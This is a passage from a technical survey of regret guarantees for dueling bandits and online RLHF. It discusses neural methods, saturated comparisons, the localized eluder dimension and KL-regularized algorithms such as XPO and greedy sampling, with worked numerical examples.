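Learning from comparisons requires a wider network than learning from numerical rewards because the estimate from comparisons has no explicit formula. With numerical rewards, a least-squares formula gives the last-layer weights and shows that their length stays bounded. With comparisons, the loss alone shows only that the length grows no faster than √t. Oh, Park and Paik start from this rough bound, use the large width to improve it to a constant, and then repeat the error analysis with that constant. They say that a direct proof of the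 constant bound would reduce the width condition to T^3.

The regret guarantee depends heavily on the assumption of a bounded distance. This assumption covers predictions that the network makes while it is still learning, so it partly amounts to assuming that the hidden layers learn well. If the distance grew like √T, the last term would be of order T^(5/3)·m^(−1/6), and the width m would have to grow like T^10 to keep it bounded.

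Shallow exploration also saves a lot of time. NVLDB took 1.7 minutes on average for 2,000 rounds, against 48.8 minutes for NDB on the same hardware. With networks of 32 or 100 units per layer, it had lower regret than NDB and the linear methods on the synthetic tasks, most of which Verma and colleagues had used.

Oh, Park and Paik ran further tests for 10,000 rounds on the reward function 10(x·θ)², with inputs of length 1. With five features and a width of 500, the joint score rule's average regret per round fell from 0.97 after 2,000 rounds to 0.39 after 10,000. With a width of 1,000, it fell from 1.73 to 0.52. The rule that pairs the best arm with its toughest competitor did slightly better at the larger width, with an average regret after 10,000 rounds of 0.42, compared with 0.54 at the smaller width. The extra width therefore made no consistent difference. Choosing both arms at random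 would give an average regret of about 4.7 per round, so all of these networks learned the task.

The algorithm did much worse with more features. The main text of the paper gives 100 features for this test and the appendix gives 20. The regret per round of the toughest-competitor rule was 9.33 after 2,000 rounds and 6.05 after 10,000. Choosing at random would give an average regret between 5 and 6, or a two-arm regret of about 11. The reported figures are probably two-arm regret, since 9.33 would otherwise be far worse than chance. If so, the learner's regret had fallen to a little over half the random level by round 10,000. At a √T rate, the regret per round would have fallen by a factor of 2.2 between the two measurements, but it fell by a factor of only 1.5.

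Variance weighting helped most in a test with Statlog, a classification dataset converted into deterministic comparisons. With the joint score rule, average regret after 200 rounds was 0.017 with the weighting and 0.199 without it. The theorem does not cover deterministic comparisons, because it requires a link function with a positive slope.

### Choosing the prompts as well

A developer who pays raters can often choose which prompts to send them. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting. Its algorithm, Neural-ADB, picks the prompt with the widest pair of responses. It then picks two responses to that prompt by the NDB rules, except that the second must differ from the first. After T comparisons, it returns a policy that gives each prompt the response with the highest predicted reward. The aim is a small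 *worst gap*, the policy's largest loss on any prompt.

Their theorem states that the worst gap falls like √(d̃/T). The proof bounds the widths through the smallest eigenvalue of V, which must grow in proportion to T. But V has one dimension for each weight, and T comparisons can cover at most T dimensions. A network as wide as the theorem requires has far more than T weights, so the smallest eigenvalue never rises above its starting value. The argument might still work if all available prompts and responses spanned fewer than T directions and the proof measured eigenvalues only within them, but the theorem does not include this condition.

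Verma and colleagues also apply NDB's regret bound to Neural-ADB, but the bound doesn't carry over because Neural-ADB must show two different responses. NDB can show the best response twice once it is confident. Neural-ADB always shows at least one other response, so if the second-best response is worse by a fixed amount on every prompt, regret grows linearly. This linear regret matters little if the only goal is a good final policy.

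In simulations with 20 features, ten arms and two hidden layers of 50 units, the version of Neural-ADB with an uncertainty bonus had a smaller worst gap than the other methods on two of three reward functions. Its average gap and regret were lower on all three. Two of the other methods also used neural networks, so this is a stronger test than NDB's comparison with linear learners.

### Raters who answer late

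Raters may also answer late or not at all. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer only if it arrives within W rounds, which happens with a known probability ρ. The paper's neural algorithm, NDB-DF, selects pairs by the same rule as NDB-UCB but changes the training labels. A comparison gets the label 1/ρ if an answer has arrived and favors the first response. Otherwise it gets 0, including when no answer has arrived.

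If ρ is 0.8 and the rater prefers the first response with probability 0.6, the label is 1.25 with probability 0.48, so its average is 0.6, the same as the preference probability. The average is too low only for the latest comparisons, whose answers may not have arrived yet. The regret bound is of order (W/ρ)·κ·d̃·√T, again for a sufficiently wide network.

The relabeling may not be necessary. In this model the delay does not depend on which response the rater prefers, so training only on the answers that have arrived uses less data but introduces no bias. But Wang and colleagues found that NDB-DF had less regret than both this simpler method and a method that fills in missing answers with the network's own predictions.

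They tested all three on synthetic rewards and on 29 prompt-optimization tasks, where the arms are 500 candidate prompts and a prompt's reward is its accuracy on 50 examples. In these tasks, the network learns to predict rewards as a nonlinear function of the prompts' embeddings, but the comparisons do not fine-tune the language model.

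## When large reward gaps make comparisons uninformative

The sigmoid is steep near a reward gap of zero but almost flat at large gaps, so κ, the inverse of its smallest slope over the possible gaps, grows quickly with the range of rewards. The neural guarantees of Verma and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, which keeps κ at about 9.5. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000, which makes any bound with κ in front of √T about 2,300 times larger.

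### Very different rewards, nearly the same preference

Suppose the clear vaccine answer has reward 5, the wordy one 3 and the wrong one −5. A mistaken reward function gives the clear answer 3 instead of 5 and is otherwise correct. The true gap between the clear and wrong answers is 10, so the wrong answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Under the mistaken function the gap is 8, and the wrong answer would win about once in 3,000. The learner needs thousands of comparisons of this pair to notice the mistake.

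Comparing the clear answer with the wordy one is a much better test. The true preference probability is 0.88, but the mistaken function predicts 0.5, so a few dozen comparisons reveal the mistake.

The *excess loss* of a reward function on a pair is its expected log loss on the rater's choice minus that of the true reward function. The mistaken function has an excess loss of 0.33 on clear against wordy and 0.0002 on clear against wrong. One comparison of the first pair is therefore about as informative as 1,600 of the second. Comparisons that carry little information because the reward gap is so large are called *saturated*.

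For the sigmoid, the inverse slope is

κ = 1/σ′(2B) = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B).

The constant κ is roughly one over the probability that the worse answer wins at the largest allowed reward gap. In the general regret bound, the number of comparisons needed for a given average regret grows like κ², so raising the reward bound B from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about five million.

Assuming that rewards are at most 1 in absolute value hides this problem. The assumption is more than a choice of units, because halving every reward changes the preference probabilities under the BTL formula. With B = 1, no answer can beat another with probability above 0.88. If a rater picks a correct answer over a wrong one 99% of the time, the reward gap is 4.6, so B must be at least 2.3 and κ at least 101.

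Human error may limit κ. If raters make a mistake in one of every 100 comparisons, regardless of the answers, no preference is stronger than 99%, and κ need not exceed about 100. Simulated raters and questions with one correct answer can produce much stronger preferences.

### Score gaps in trained reward models

The evidence on trained reward models is patchy, but it suggests that gaps well above 2 occur. In the usage example on Hugging Face's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* page, the reward model gives two responses scores of 2.33 and 12.44. On the BTL scale, this gap of 10.1 would mean that the lower-scored response wins about once in 25,000 comparisons. However, this is a single demonstration pair, and a model's scores need not be on the BTL scale.

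Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on preference labels from a reward model. With their baseline method, the average score on a standard set of test prompts rose from −6.0 after the first round of training to about 0 after the third, so on at least some prompts the answers from these two rounds must have differed by about 6 points or more.

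Reward scales also vary between models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that several reward models give to single tokens and found striking differences in scale and range. For S-Gem-27B, the average score was about −30 and the standard deviation was at least 3.5. Single tokens are not realistic answers, so these figures are weak evidence of the gaps a learner would face.

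In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the scores of many responses to the same prompt formed two clusters for all three reward models tested. The paper suggests that BTL training may cause this by pushing the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. The plotted examples are school math problems, so the clusters may also reflect correct and incorrect answers. In either case, comparisons between clusters would be more saturated than comparisons within a cluster.

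Reward gaps also depend on how developers build their training pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that when preferred responses are the best of N samples, the gaps in the learned reward grow linearly with N. The gap between two responses grows faster when many of the model's typical responses rank between them. For example, suppose each winner is the best of N samples and each loser is a separate single sample. The BTL reward that fits these data is (N − 1)·log(0.9/0.5) higher for a response at the 90th percentile than for the median response. This difference is 1.8 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16.

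A trained model can also overestimate reward gaps, because the training loss on a correctly predicted comparison keeps falling as the two scores move further apart. None of these figures measures how often a dueling bandit would choose saturated pairs.

### How κ gets into the eluder dimension

In the regret bound for general reward classes, κ appears in the confidence radius but not in the eluder dimension, which measures surprises in reward gaps. Measuring surprises by excess loss instead of in reward gaps removes κ from the radius, but it can make the eluder dimension very large.

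Suppose the true gap is −10 on many different pairs, and another reward function predicts −8 on all earlier pairs and 0 on a new one. Its excess loss is 0.0002 on each earlier pair and 0.69 on the new one. The losses on earlier pairs add up to 0.69 only after about 3,500 pairs, so the new pair can still be a surprise after more than 3,000 comparisons. If we measure error in the gaps instead, the function is off by 2 on each earlier pair and by 10 on the new one. After 25 earlier pairs, the squared errors sum to 100, which equals the squared error on the new pair, so the new pair no longer counts as a surprise.

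Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that this kind of growth occurs even for linear functions passed through a sigmoid. Let S be the bound on the length of the weight vector, which corresponds to 2B in a dueling bandit. For S of at least 4, at least two features and an accuracy of at most 1/8, they construct a problem whose eluder dimension is at least

(d − 1)/(4b) · e^(b/4300),

where b is the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down.

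The formula is exponential in S if there are enough features, but it grows very slowly because of the constant 4300. With 1,001 features and S = 10, it gives only about 25. It does not exceed d − 1 until S is about 53,000.

The constant is partly a simplification, because the weakest case, S = 4, determines it. The exponent in the full theorem approaches S/40 for large S. Even with that exponent, the bound does not exceed d − 1 until S reaches about 290, which corresponds to odds of e^290 to 1. The result therefore rules out a general bound without exponential dependence on S, but it does not prove that gaps of 10 cause a problem in practice.

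### Limiting the dimension to small losses

The *localized eluder dimension* removes κ by considering only reward functions that fit the earlier comparisons very closely. A query is ω-independent of earlier queries if some reward function has total excess loss at most ω on the earlier queries and excess loss more than ω on the new one. The localized dimension between ε and η is the length of the longest sequence in which each query is ω-independent of the ones before it, for a single ω between ε and η. Without the upper limit η, this is the ordinary eluder dimension of the excess losses.

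For linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues adapt the result to comparisons and take η to be at most 1/(4κ), which is about 0.00001 when B = 5. The function in the example above has an excess loss of 0.0002 on a single earlier pair. This exceeds the limit, so the function is excluded and the long sequence is no longer possible. The localized dimension is then at most a constant times d·log(1 + B²/ε).

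The proof moves each surprising function toward the true one until its excess loss on the new query is exactly ω. The moved function's gap errors on the sequence are then at most 1. When a gap changes by at most 1, the sigmoid's slope changes by at most a factor of e, so the usual linear argument applies.

This step requires every weighted average of a candidate and the true reward function to belong to the class. Linear classes have this property, but the average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. Localization also does not remove the exponential lower bound for ReLU networks. A hidden peak of height 0.01 has an excess loss of about 0.00001 at its center, well below the limit of 0.026 for B = 1, and none elsewhere.

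### Choosing an opponent with SI-CDB

Zhang and colleagues use the localized dimension to analyze an algorithm called SI-CDB, short for saturation-insensitive contextual dueling bandits. In each round, it

- fits a reward function r̂ by maximum likelihood and shows its favorite response as arm a,
- keeps every reward function whose total log loss is within β of the loss of r̂,
- chooses the arm b and the function r from this set that maximize 2r(b) − r̂(b) − 2r(a).

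Up to a constant, the last expression is the fitted reward of b plus twice the amount by which r increases b's lead over a. It therefore favors opponents that have a high fitted reward or whose gap to a is uncertain.

If the true reward function is in the confidence set, this rule gives

two-arm regret ≤ (error of r̂ about the gap) + 2·(error of r about the gap),

where both errors concern the pair shown. The gap between the two arms is the difference between their individual regrets, so it can never exceed the two-arm regret. If both errors are at most u, the regret and the true gap are at most 3u, and the estimated gaps are at most 4u. With u = 0.25, all of these gaps lie between −1 and 1, where the slope of the sigmoid is at least 0.197.

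Low regret therefore makes comparisons informative, but only if the regret counts both arms. A learner that always compared the correct answer with a clearly wrong one would have no regret for its first arm, yet almost every comparison would have the same result.

The special coefficients in the selection rule seem unnecessary. The simpler rule from the general derivation chooses b and r to maximize r(b) − r(a). Let g*, ĝ and g_r be the gaps r(a) − r(b) under the true, fitted and chosen reward functions.

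- The best arm's true lead over a is at most −g_r, so the two-arm regret is at most g* − 2g_r.
- Arm a is the favorite under r̂, so ĝ is at least 0 and adding it cannot make the bound smaller.
- The result is ĝ + g* − 2g_r, which equals (ĝ − g*) + 2(g* − g_r).

This is the same inequality, and the rest of the proof uses only it and the fact that both functions lie in the confidence set, so the theorem should also hold for the simpler rule. For linear rewards with an ellipsoidal confidence set, the simpler rule is the toughest-competitor rule, and SI-CDB uses twice that rule's uncertainty bonus. Zhang and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence on whether the larger bonus helps. The better bound seems to come from the log-loss confidence set and the localized analysis, not from the choice of coefficients.

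### Counting small and large errors separately

The analysis separates rounds with small and large gap errors using a threshold u, which the algorithm does not need as an input. In a small-error round, both gap errors are at most u. The sigmoid is steep there, so a gap error produces a noticeable excess loss, and the localized dimension limits the sum of these losses. Cauchy-Schwarz then gives a regret bound for these rounds that grows like √T, with no factor of κ.

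In a large-error round, at least one error exceeds u, but the comparison may be saturated, so its excess loss could be as small as σ′(2B)·u²/2. The localized dimension still limits the number of these rounds, which grows with κ but depends on T only through logarithms. Each such round adds at most 4B to the regret.

Together, these give Zhang and colleagues' theorem. With high probability, for every u > 0,

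regret ≤ 3·√(2T·Γ/σ′(4u)) + 4B·(8β/(u²·σ′(2B)) + 1)·D_u + 8B.

D_u is the localized dimension at an excess loss of σ′(2B)·u²/2. Up to a logarithm, Γ is about β times the localized dimension for small-error rounds. β grows like B times the log covering number. The proof adds the large-error rounds for both r̂ and r, so the formula should apparently have 8B instead of 4B.

For linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues set u to 1/√κ, which is 0.0067 for B = 5. The bound becomes, apart from logarithms,

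d·√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)².

The √T term matches the known lower bound in its dependence on d and T. It also improves on the leading term of Di, He and Gu's 2025 linear algorithm, which is d·B^(3/2)·√T. That algorithm weights each comparison by the estimated slope of the sigmoid, which requires known features.

The other term depends on T only through logarithms, but it is enormous when B is large. The table gives its size for 10 features, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

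| Reward bound B | Strongest preference allowed | κ | d²B²κ² | Comparisons before the √T term is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 9,100 | 820,000 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 57 | 1.3 million | 8 billion |
| 3 | 0.998 | 405 | 150 million | 7 × 10^13 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^21 |

With B = 5, two-arm regret cannot exceed 20 per round, so the bound is vacuous for the first 60 billion comparisons. It is weaker than the older rate of κ·d·√T until about 3 × 10^13 comparisons. The true thresholds are even higher, because the confidence radius β alone is about 65,000 after a million comparisons if δ = 0.05.

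The square on κ seems avoidable. Bakhtiari and colleagues' bound for logistic bandits with numerical costs contains the exponential factor only once, because it sorts the rounds by excess loss instead of gap error. The same approach appears to work for comparisons. If both excess losses in a round are at most 1/(4κ), the gap errors are at most 0.71 even where the sigmoid is flattest. The true gap is then at most about 2.1, and the slope between the true and estimated gaps is at least 0.05, so the √T term still does not include κ. The number of remaining rounds grows like κ instead of κ².

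This would reduce the constant term to about d²B²κ, or 5.5 × 10^7 for d = 10 and B = 5. The √T term would exceed the constant term after about 6 × 10^12 comparisons instead of 3 × 10^21. The bound would still be vacuous for the first three million comparisons and cover only linear rewards. For neural networks, the theorem holds if the true reward function is in the class, but nobody seems to have bounded the localized dimension. Running SI-CDB exactly would also require searching the whole confidence set.

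### Improving the opponent in stages

Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor in online RLHF, where a language model generates responses and learns from comparisons during training. According to their paper, all earlier guarantees for this setting grew exponentially with the reward range, and Xie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this might be unavoidable.

Some training methods compare a response from the current model with one from the model at the start of training. As the current model improves, its responses win almost every time, even if they are far from the best. For example, a clear answer and a wordy one would both almost always beat a wrong answer, so comparing each with the wrong answer gives little information about which of the two is better.

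Chen and colleagues first measure regret in preferences. They fix a *sampler*, a language model that writes the second response in every comparison, and define the loss of a round as

P(best response beats the sampler's) − P(current response beats the sampler's).

If the sampler gives the wrong vaccine answer, showing the wordy answer instead of the clear one adds only 0.0003 to the preference regret, although it lowers the reward by 2. A learner can keep preference regret small without distinguishing the two answers, so the bound does not need to include κ. The paper's subroutine, POPO, fits the earlier comparisons and adds a bonus for policies with a high predicted win rate against the sampler. Its total preference regret is at most about √(d·T·log M), where M is the number of reward functions in the class, provided the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small enough.

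Low preference regret implies low reward regret only if the sampler is good. Chen and colleagues prove that when the current response's reward exceeds the sampler's by at most 1, its reward regret is at most 40B times its preference regret. The full algorithm, SE-POPO, gets a good enough sampler by running POPO repeatedly and using each resulting policy as the next sampler. If the best response beats the sampler almost every time, a policy with low preference regret must also beat it well over half the time, so the new policy's reward is higher than the old sampler's by a constant amount. About 2B stages are enough, which is about ten when B = 5.

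The final guarantee is in terms of reward. SE-POPO finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best after about

d·(2B)^7·log M / ε²

comparisons, apart from constants and logarithms. For B = 5, the factor (2B)^7 is 10 million, compared with 490 million for κ². For B = 2 it is about 16,000, compared with 3,200 for κ², so the polynomial bound is better only when rewards are large.

This result is not directly comparable with SI-CDB's because it bounds the loss of the final policy but not the regret during training, when a weak sampler may supply the second response. Its main theorem also assumes that the preference probability itself is a linear function of d known features of the pair. Under the BTL model, linear rewards generally give preference probabilities that are not linear in the same features. Chen and colleagues also extend the result to general classes, using another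 complexity measure.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SE-POPO did slightly better than existing methods. After three rounds of training, its responses beat the starting model's on 73.3% of held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They left out part of the exploration bonus because it was too slow to compute. SE-POPO and XPO produced slightly longer responses than DPO.

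They tested the effect of the opponent more directly by training with DPO in two ways. When both responses came from the current model, the final model beat the starting model on 91.2% of prompts and had an average score of about 0. When one response came from the starting model, the final model won on 89.4% and averaged −2.6. The paper's table for this test reverses the two average scores, but its text and main results suggest that this is an error. The win rates are close although the average scores differ by 2.6 points, as one would expect if comparisons with the starting model were saturated.

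## Bounds that rely on regression, coverage or regularization instead

A regret bound can use the accuracy of a regression method that predicts the rater's choices, the overlap between candidate policies, or a penalty that keeps the learner near a starting policy. These approaches remove or weaken the bound's dependence on the eluder dimension, which counts surprises in the reward class, but they introduce other quantities that can also be exponentially large.

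### Predicting choices and randomizing the pair

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) separates prediction from exploration. Its algorithm, MinMaxDB, uses an *online regression oracle*, any method that predicts outcomes one at a time and learns from each result.

Let F(a, b) be the average result of comparing a with b, where a win for a counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In the vaccine example, F is 0.46 for clear against wordy and 0.91 for clear against wrong. In each round, MinMaxDB

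- gets a prediction F̂(a, b) from the oracle for every pair of the K arms,
- finds probabilities p such that Σ_b F̂(i, b)·p(b) + 2/(γ·p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ for every arm i,
- draws both arms independently from p and passes the rater's choice to the oracle.

The sum in the second step is arm i's predicted lead over an arm drawn from p. An arm can therefore have a low probability only if it is predicted to lose to such an arm. A larger γ means less exploration. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that suitable probabilities exist whenever γ is at least 2K, and a small convex program finds them.

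They measure *best-response regret*, the average lead of the strongest possible opponent over the two arms shown. Under the BTL model, that opponent is always the best arm, so showing the wordy answer and the wrong answer gives a regret of (0.46 + 0.91)/2, or about 0.68.

The proof needs one inequality. Let i be the best arm and e the oracle's error on the pair (i, b). For any e,

e ≤ (γ·p(i)/4)·e² + 1/(γ·p(i)).

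Averaging over b and adding the selection condition gives

regret of the round ≤ 5K/γ + (γ/4)·(expected squared error on the pair shown).

The learner shows the pair (i, b) with probability p(i)·p(b), so an error about the best arm also adds to the oracle's expected squared error. With the best choice of γ, the total regret is at most

√(5·K·T·Reg),

where Reg limits how far the oracle's total squared loss can exceed that of the best function in the class. For a class of M functions, a weighted average of their predictions achieves a Reg of at most 8·log M. The bound holds once T is at least 4K·Reg.

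The eluder dimension does not appear in the bound. For a class of M = 10^14 ReLU functions with hidden peaks, the eluder dimension is about 10^14, but log M is only about 32.

The bound also avoids κ. For gaps g up to 2B, the lead 2σ(g) − 1 is at least g·tanh(B)/(2B), so two-arm regret is at most 4B/tanh(B) times best-response regret. At B = 1, this factor is 5.3 and κ is 9.5. At B = 5, they are 20 and 22,000. The conversion works because the benchmark is the best arm. Any arm that is much worse loses to it almost every time, so its regret measured in preferences is also close to the maximum.

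With a class of 1,000 functions, sixteen arms and B = 1, the average two-arm regret is at most 3.5 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.35 after a million. The general eluder bound gives limits of 8 and 0.8 for the same class size with D = 10.

### A short list of drafts or every possible text

K is small if a language model first drafts a few responses and the learner chooses among them. With sixteen drafts per prompt, K is 16 no matter how many prompts arrive, whereas the eluder dimension can grow with the number of prompts. But the guarantee then compares the learner with the best draft, which may be much worse than the best possible response.

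If every text is an arm, K is astronomical. There are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* gives a formula that shows what happens to the selection rule. When the class consists of reward functions, every arm except the predicted favorite can have probability

1/(K + γ·(predicted reward of the favorite − predicted reward of the arm)),

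and the favorite gets the rest. Suppose the predicted rewards of the four vaccine answers are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. With γ = 20, the clear answer has probability 0.78 and the others have 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04. With γ = 200, the clear answer has probability 0.97. But if K is far larger than γ, every arm has a probability of about 1/K, and the learner shows random strings of tokens.

The same paper proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem, so no selection rule can avoid the dependence on K for all classes. Removing K requires an assumption about how the rewards of different responses are related, such as linearity.

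The class size is still a problem for large networks. If each of nine billion weights can take 100 values, log M is about 4 × 10^10, and with sixteen arms MinMaxDB's theorem applies only after 2 × 10^13 comparisons. But the proof requires only that the oracle's predictions be close to the true preference probabilities on the pairs shown, no matter how it obtains them. A fine-tuned reward model that learned quickly enough would therefore give low regret, and an experiment with a simulated rater could measure this.

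### Asking only when the answer could matter

MinMaxDB queries the rater in every round. AURORA, the algorithm in *Active Queries*, also selects two arms each round but can skip the query. It keeps the preference functions that nearly agree with the oracle's past predictions and finds the best arm under each. If they all share the same best arm, that arm is the true best one with high probability, so AURORA selects it twice without querying the rater.

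If the list is longer, AURORA requests a comparison. At first it draws both arms uniformly from the list. Once its running estimate of regret reaches order √T, it switches to probabilities like MinMaxDB's.

Let Δ be the smallest lead of the best arm over any other arm, across all contexts. Whenever two arms remain on the list, some function that still fits ranks another arm at least as high as the true best one. This function is wrong about the pair by at least Δ, and the eluder dimension at accuracy Δ, written D, limits how often that can happen. Apart from logarithms, the bounds are

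- regret ≤ the smaller of √(KβT) and K²β²D/Δ,
- questions ≤ the smaller of T and K³β³D²/Δ²,

where β is the confidence radius, which grows with the regression regret.

A large eluder dimension can therefore remove the savings but cannot worsen the √T guarantee. D can also be far smaller than in the general bound, because it is measured at accuracy Δ instead of 1/T².

The constants are still too large for the query bound to be useful. For sixteen arms, 1,000 reward functions, gaps of at most 1, D = 10 and Δ = 0.5, β is about 3,800 and the second query bound is about 10^17. Drafts from one language model also often include two that are almost equally good, which makes Δ close to zero. The paper has a version without a minimum gap, but its bounds grow with the number of prompts that have near-ties. In the worst case, the number of queries can't be kept small, because any algorithm with regret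 of order √(KT) on every problem needs a number of queries proportional to T on some of them.

### When policies overlap

A language model does not choose from a complete list of texts. It samples from its *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, the model before this stage of training. The objective is

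average reward − τ·(average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y from π).

The average in the second term is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the policy π and the reference, and τ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference gives the clear answer a probability of 10% and the wordy one 90%, and the clear answer's reward is 1 higher. The best policy then gives the clear answer a probability of 45% if τ = 0.5 and 99.96% if τ = 0.1.

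Solving this formula for the reward gives τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in reward gaps, so every policy implies a set of gaps, which DPO fits to comparisons by maximum likelihood. But DPO learns little about responses it never samples. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that even with two responses, there is a reference policy for which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best objective value for ½·e^(1/(8τ)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds for τ = 0.01 and 36 billion for τ = 0.005. The reference policy gives the better response such a low probability that it may not appear in that many rounds.

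XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It then chooses the next policy by minimizing the DPO loss plus a small multiple of the log-probabilities of the reference responses seen so far. The added term moves probability toward other responses. This is a form of optimism, because a policy that gives the reference responses low probability implies that better responses exist.

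The guarantee replaces the eluder dimension with *coverability*, the smallest number C for which there is a single distribution μ under which no policy in the class gives any response more than C times its probability under μ. For one prompt, C is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy gives the response. Suppose one policy gives the four vaccine answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Then C is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.6.

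A small C limits how often training can reach new responses. A response y counts as new until the probabilities that earlier policies gave it add up to C·μ(y). The policy that brings the sum to this threshold can add at most another C·μ(y), so the total probability given to y while it is new is at most 2C·μ(y). Summing over all responses gives at most 2C, regardless of the number of rounds or the complexity of the reward functions.

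With high probability, the best policy found in T rounds then falls short of the best objective value by at most about

(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C·log M/T),

apart from logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and R, V bounds the rewards that the policies imply, and M is the number of policies in the class.

In the ReLU example, the hidden peaks are only 0.01 high, so with τ = 0.01, no optimal policy gives any response more than e times its reference probability. C is therefore at most e, or about 2.7, however large the eluder dimension is. XPO may still miss the peak, but with this penalty the best policy is so close to the reference that missing it adds almost no regret. With τ = 0.0001, the same argument only shows that C is at most e^100.

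In general, C is at most e^(V/τ) and at most the number of possible texts. Both limits are too large to be useful when responses are long and the penalty is weak. The theorem is useful only if the policies in the class favor the same fairly small set of responses.

The policy class must also contain the best policy for the regularized objective. This assumption, called *policy realizability*, amounts to assuming that the reward is realizable, since policies and reward gaps determine each other. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a nonconvex loss.

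If rewards lie between −B and B, the range R is 2B and e^(2R) is about κ², so the number of comparisons needed grows as κ⁴. Chen and colleagues later removed this kind of exponential dependence.

### Why a penalty can make regret logarithmic

XPO's theorem gives an error of order 1/√T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a faster rate for a simpler algorithm when the penalty is fixed. Each round, the learner fits a reward function to all comparisons so far, then samples one response from the policy that is optimal for that function and the other from the reference policy. The algorithm adds no bonus for uncertainty.

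The rate is faster because the regularized objective is flat near its maximum. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, the true reward gap is 0.5 and τ is 1. A learner that estimates the gap as 0.3 loses 0.0048 in the objective, while one that estimates it as 0.4 loses 0.0012. Halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore reduces the loss by a factor of four.

If errors shrink like 1/√t after t comparisons, squared errors shrink like 1/t. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, whereas the sum of 1/√t is about 2√T.

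The penalty also makes the learner explore. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that is optimal for some reward function gives each response a probability between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its reference probability. Data from one such policy therefore contain some information about every response another such policy could produce.

Wu and colleagues define regret as the total shortfall in the regularized objective. For M reward functions that include the true one, their proof bounds it by

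(4/τ)·e^(2/τ + 1)·D·log(MT/δ).

The theorem states the exponential factor as e^(1/τ), which is smaller than the proof supports. D is a variant of the eluder dimension that sums squared surprises, each capped at 1. For linear rewards, D grows like the number of features times log T.

With 1,000 reward functions, D = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the average regret falls below 1 after about 16,000 comparisons if τ = 1 and after about 2 × 10^13 if τ = 0.1.

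The eluder dimension D seems unnecessary for this algorithm. Wu and colleagues' separate theorem for comparisons collected in advance uses coverage of the reference policy instead of D. In the online algorithm, every policy gives each response at least e^(−1/τ) times its reference probability, so the data always have this coverage. The squared error after t rounds should then be of order (log M)/t, regardless of D. Summing these errors replaces D with about 1.5·(1 + log T) and leaves the exponential factor unchanged.

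That factor is harder to avoid. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary for greedy sampling, but Xie and colleagues' argument against online DPO seems to apply. If the best response has a reference probability of e^(−1/(4τ)), a greedy learner may need about e^(1/(4τ)) rounds to sample it once.

In simulations with six actions, five features and τ = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimistic methods, but the regret curves had nearly the same shape. Greedy sampling also converged with τ = 1/2 and τ = 1/3. These penalties are all strong enough to keep the policy fairly close to the reference, so the simulations provide little evidence about problems where the best response is rare.

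### How this fits with the √T lower bounds

Proofs of order-√T lower bounds on regret typically use arms whose rewards differ by about 1/√T. The learner cannot reliably tell which arm is better within T rounds, and each wrong choice adds about 1/√T to the regret, so the total regret is of order √T.

With a fixed penalty and a reference policy that chooses each of two such arms 50% of the time, the optimal policy also chooses each close to 50% of the time. Mistaking which arm is better adds only about 1/(2τT) to the regularized regret per round, or 1/(2τ) in total, so the lower bound does not apply.

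Greedy sampling's regret also counts only the first response, and the second always comes from the reference policy. If the reference policy is worse than the best policy by a fixed amount, regret counted over both responses grows linearly with T, even in the regularized objective.

To bound ordinary reward regret, the learner has to weaken the penalty as T grows. The penalty can increase this regret by up to τ·log(1/q) per round, where q is the reference probability of the best response. But the greedy bound contains e^(2/τ), so τ cannot fall much faster than 2/log T. The average reward regret then falls only like 1/log T, much more slowly than 1/√T.

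### Optimism and other penalties

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, avoid the exponential factor for the KL penalty by going back to optimism. Their algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the fitted reward and compares responses from the current and previous policies. As in Feng and Fu's algorithm, each policy appears at most twice, so the logarithmic bound carries over to both responses. Apart from constants, the bound is

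(1/τ)·A·D·log(MT/δ),

where A depends on the penalty and equals 1 for KL. Setting τ to about 1/√T then gives ordinary reward regret of order √T, apart from logarithms and the factor D. This is consistent with the lower bounds.

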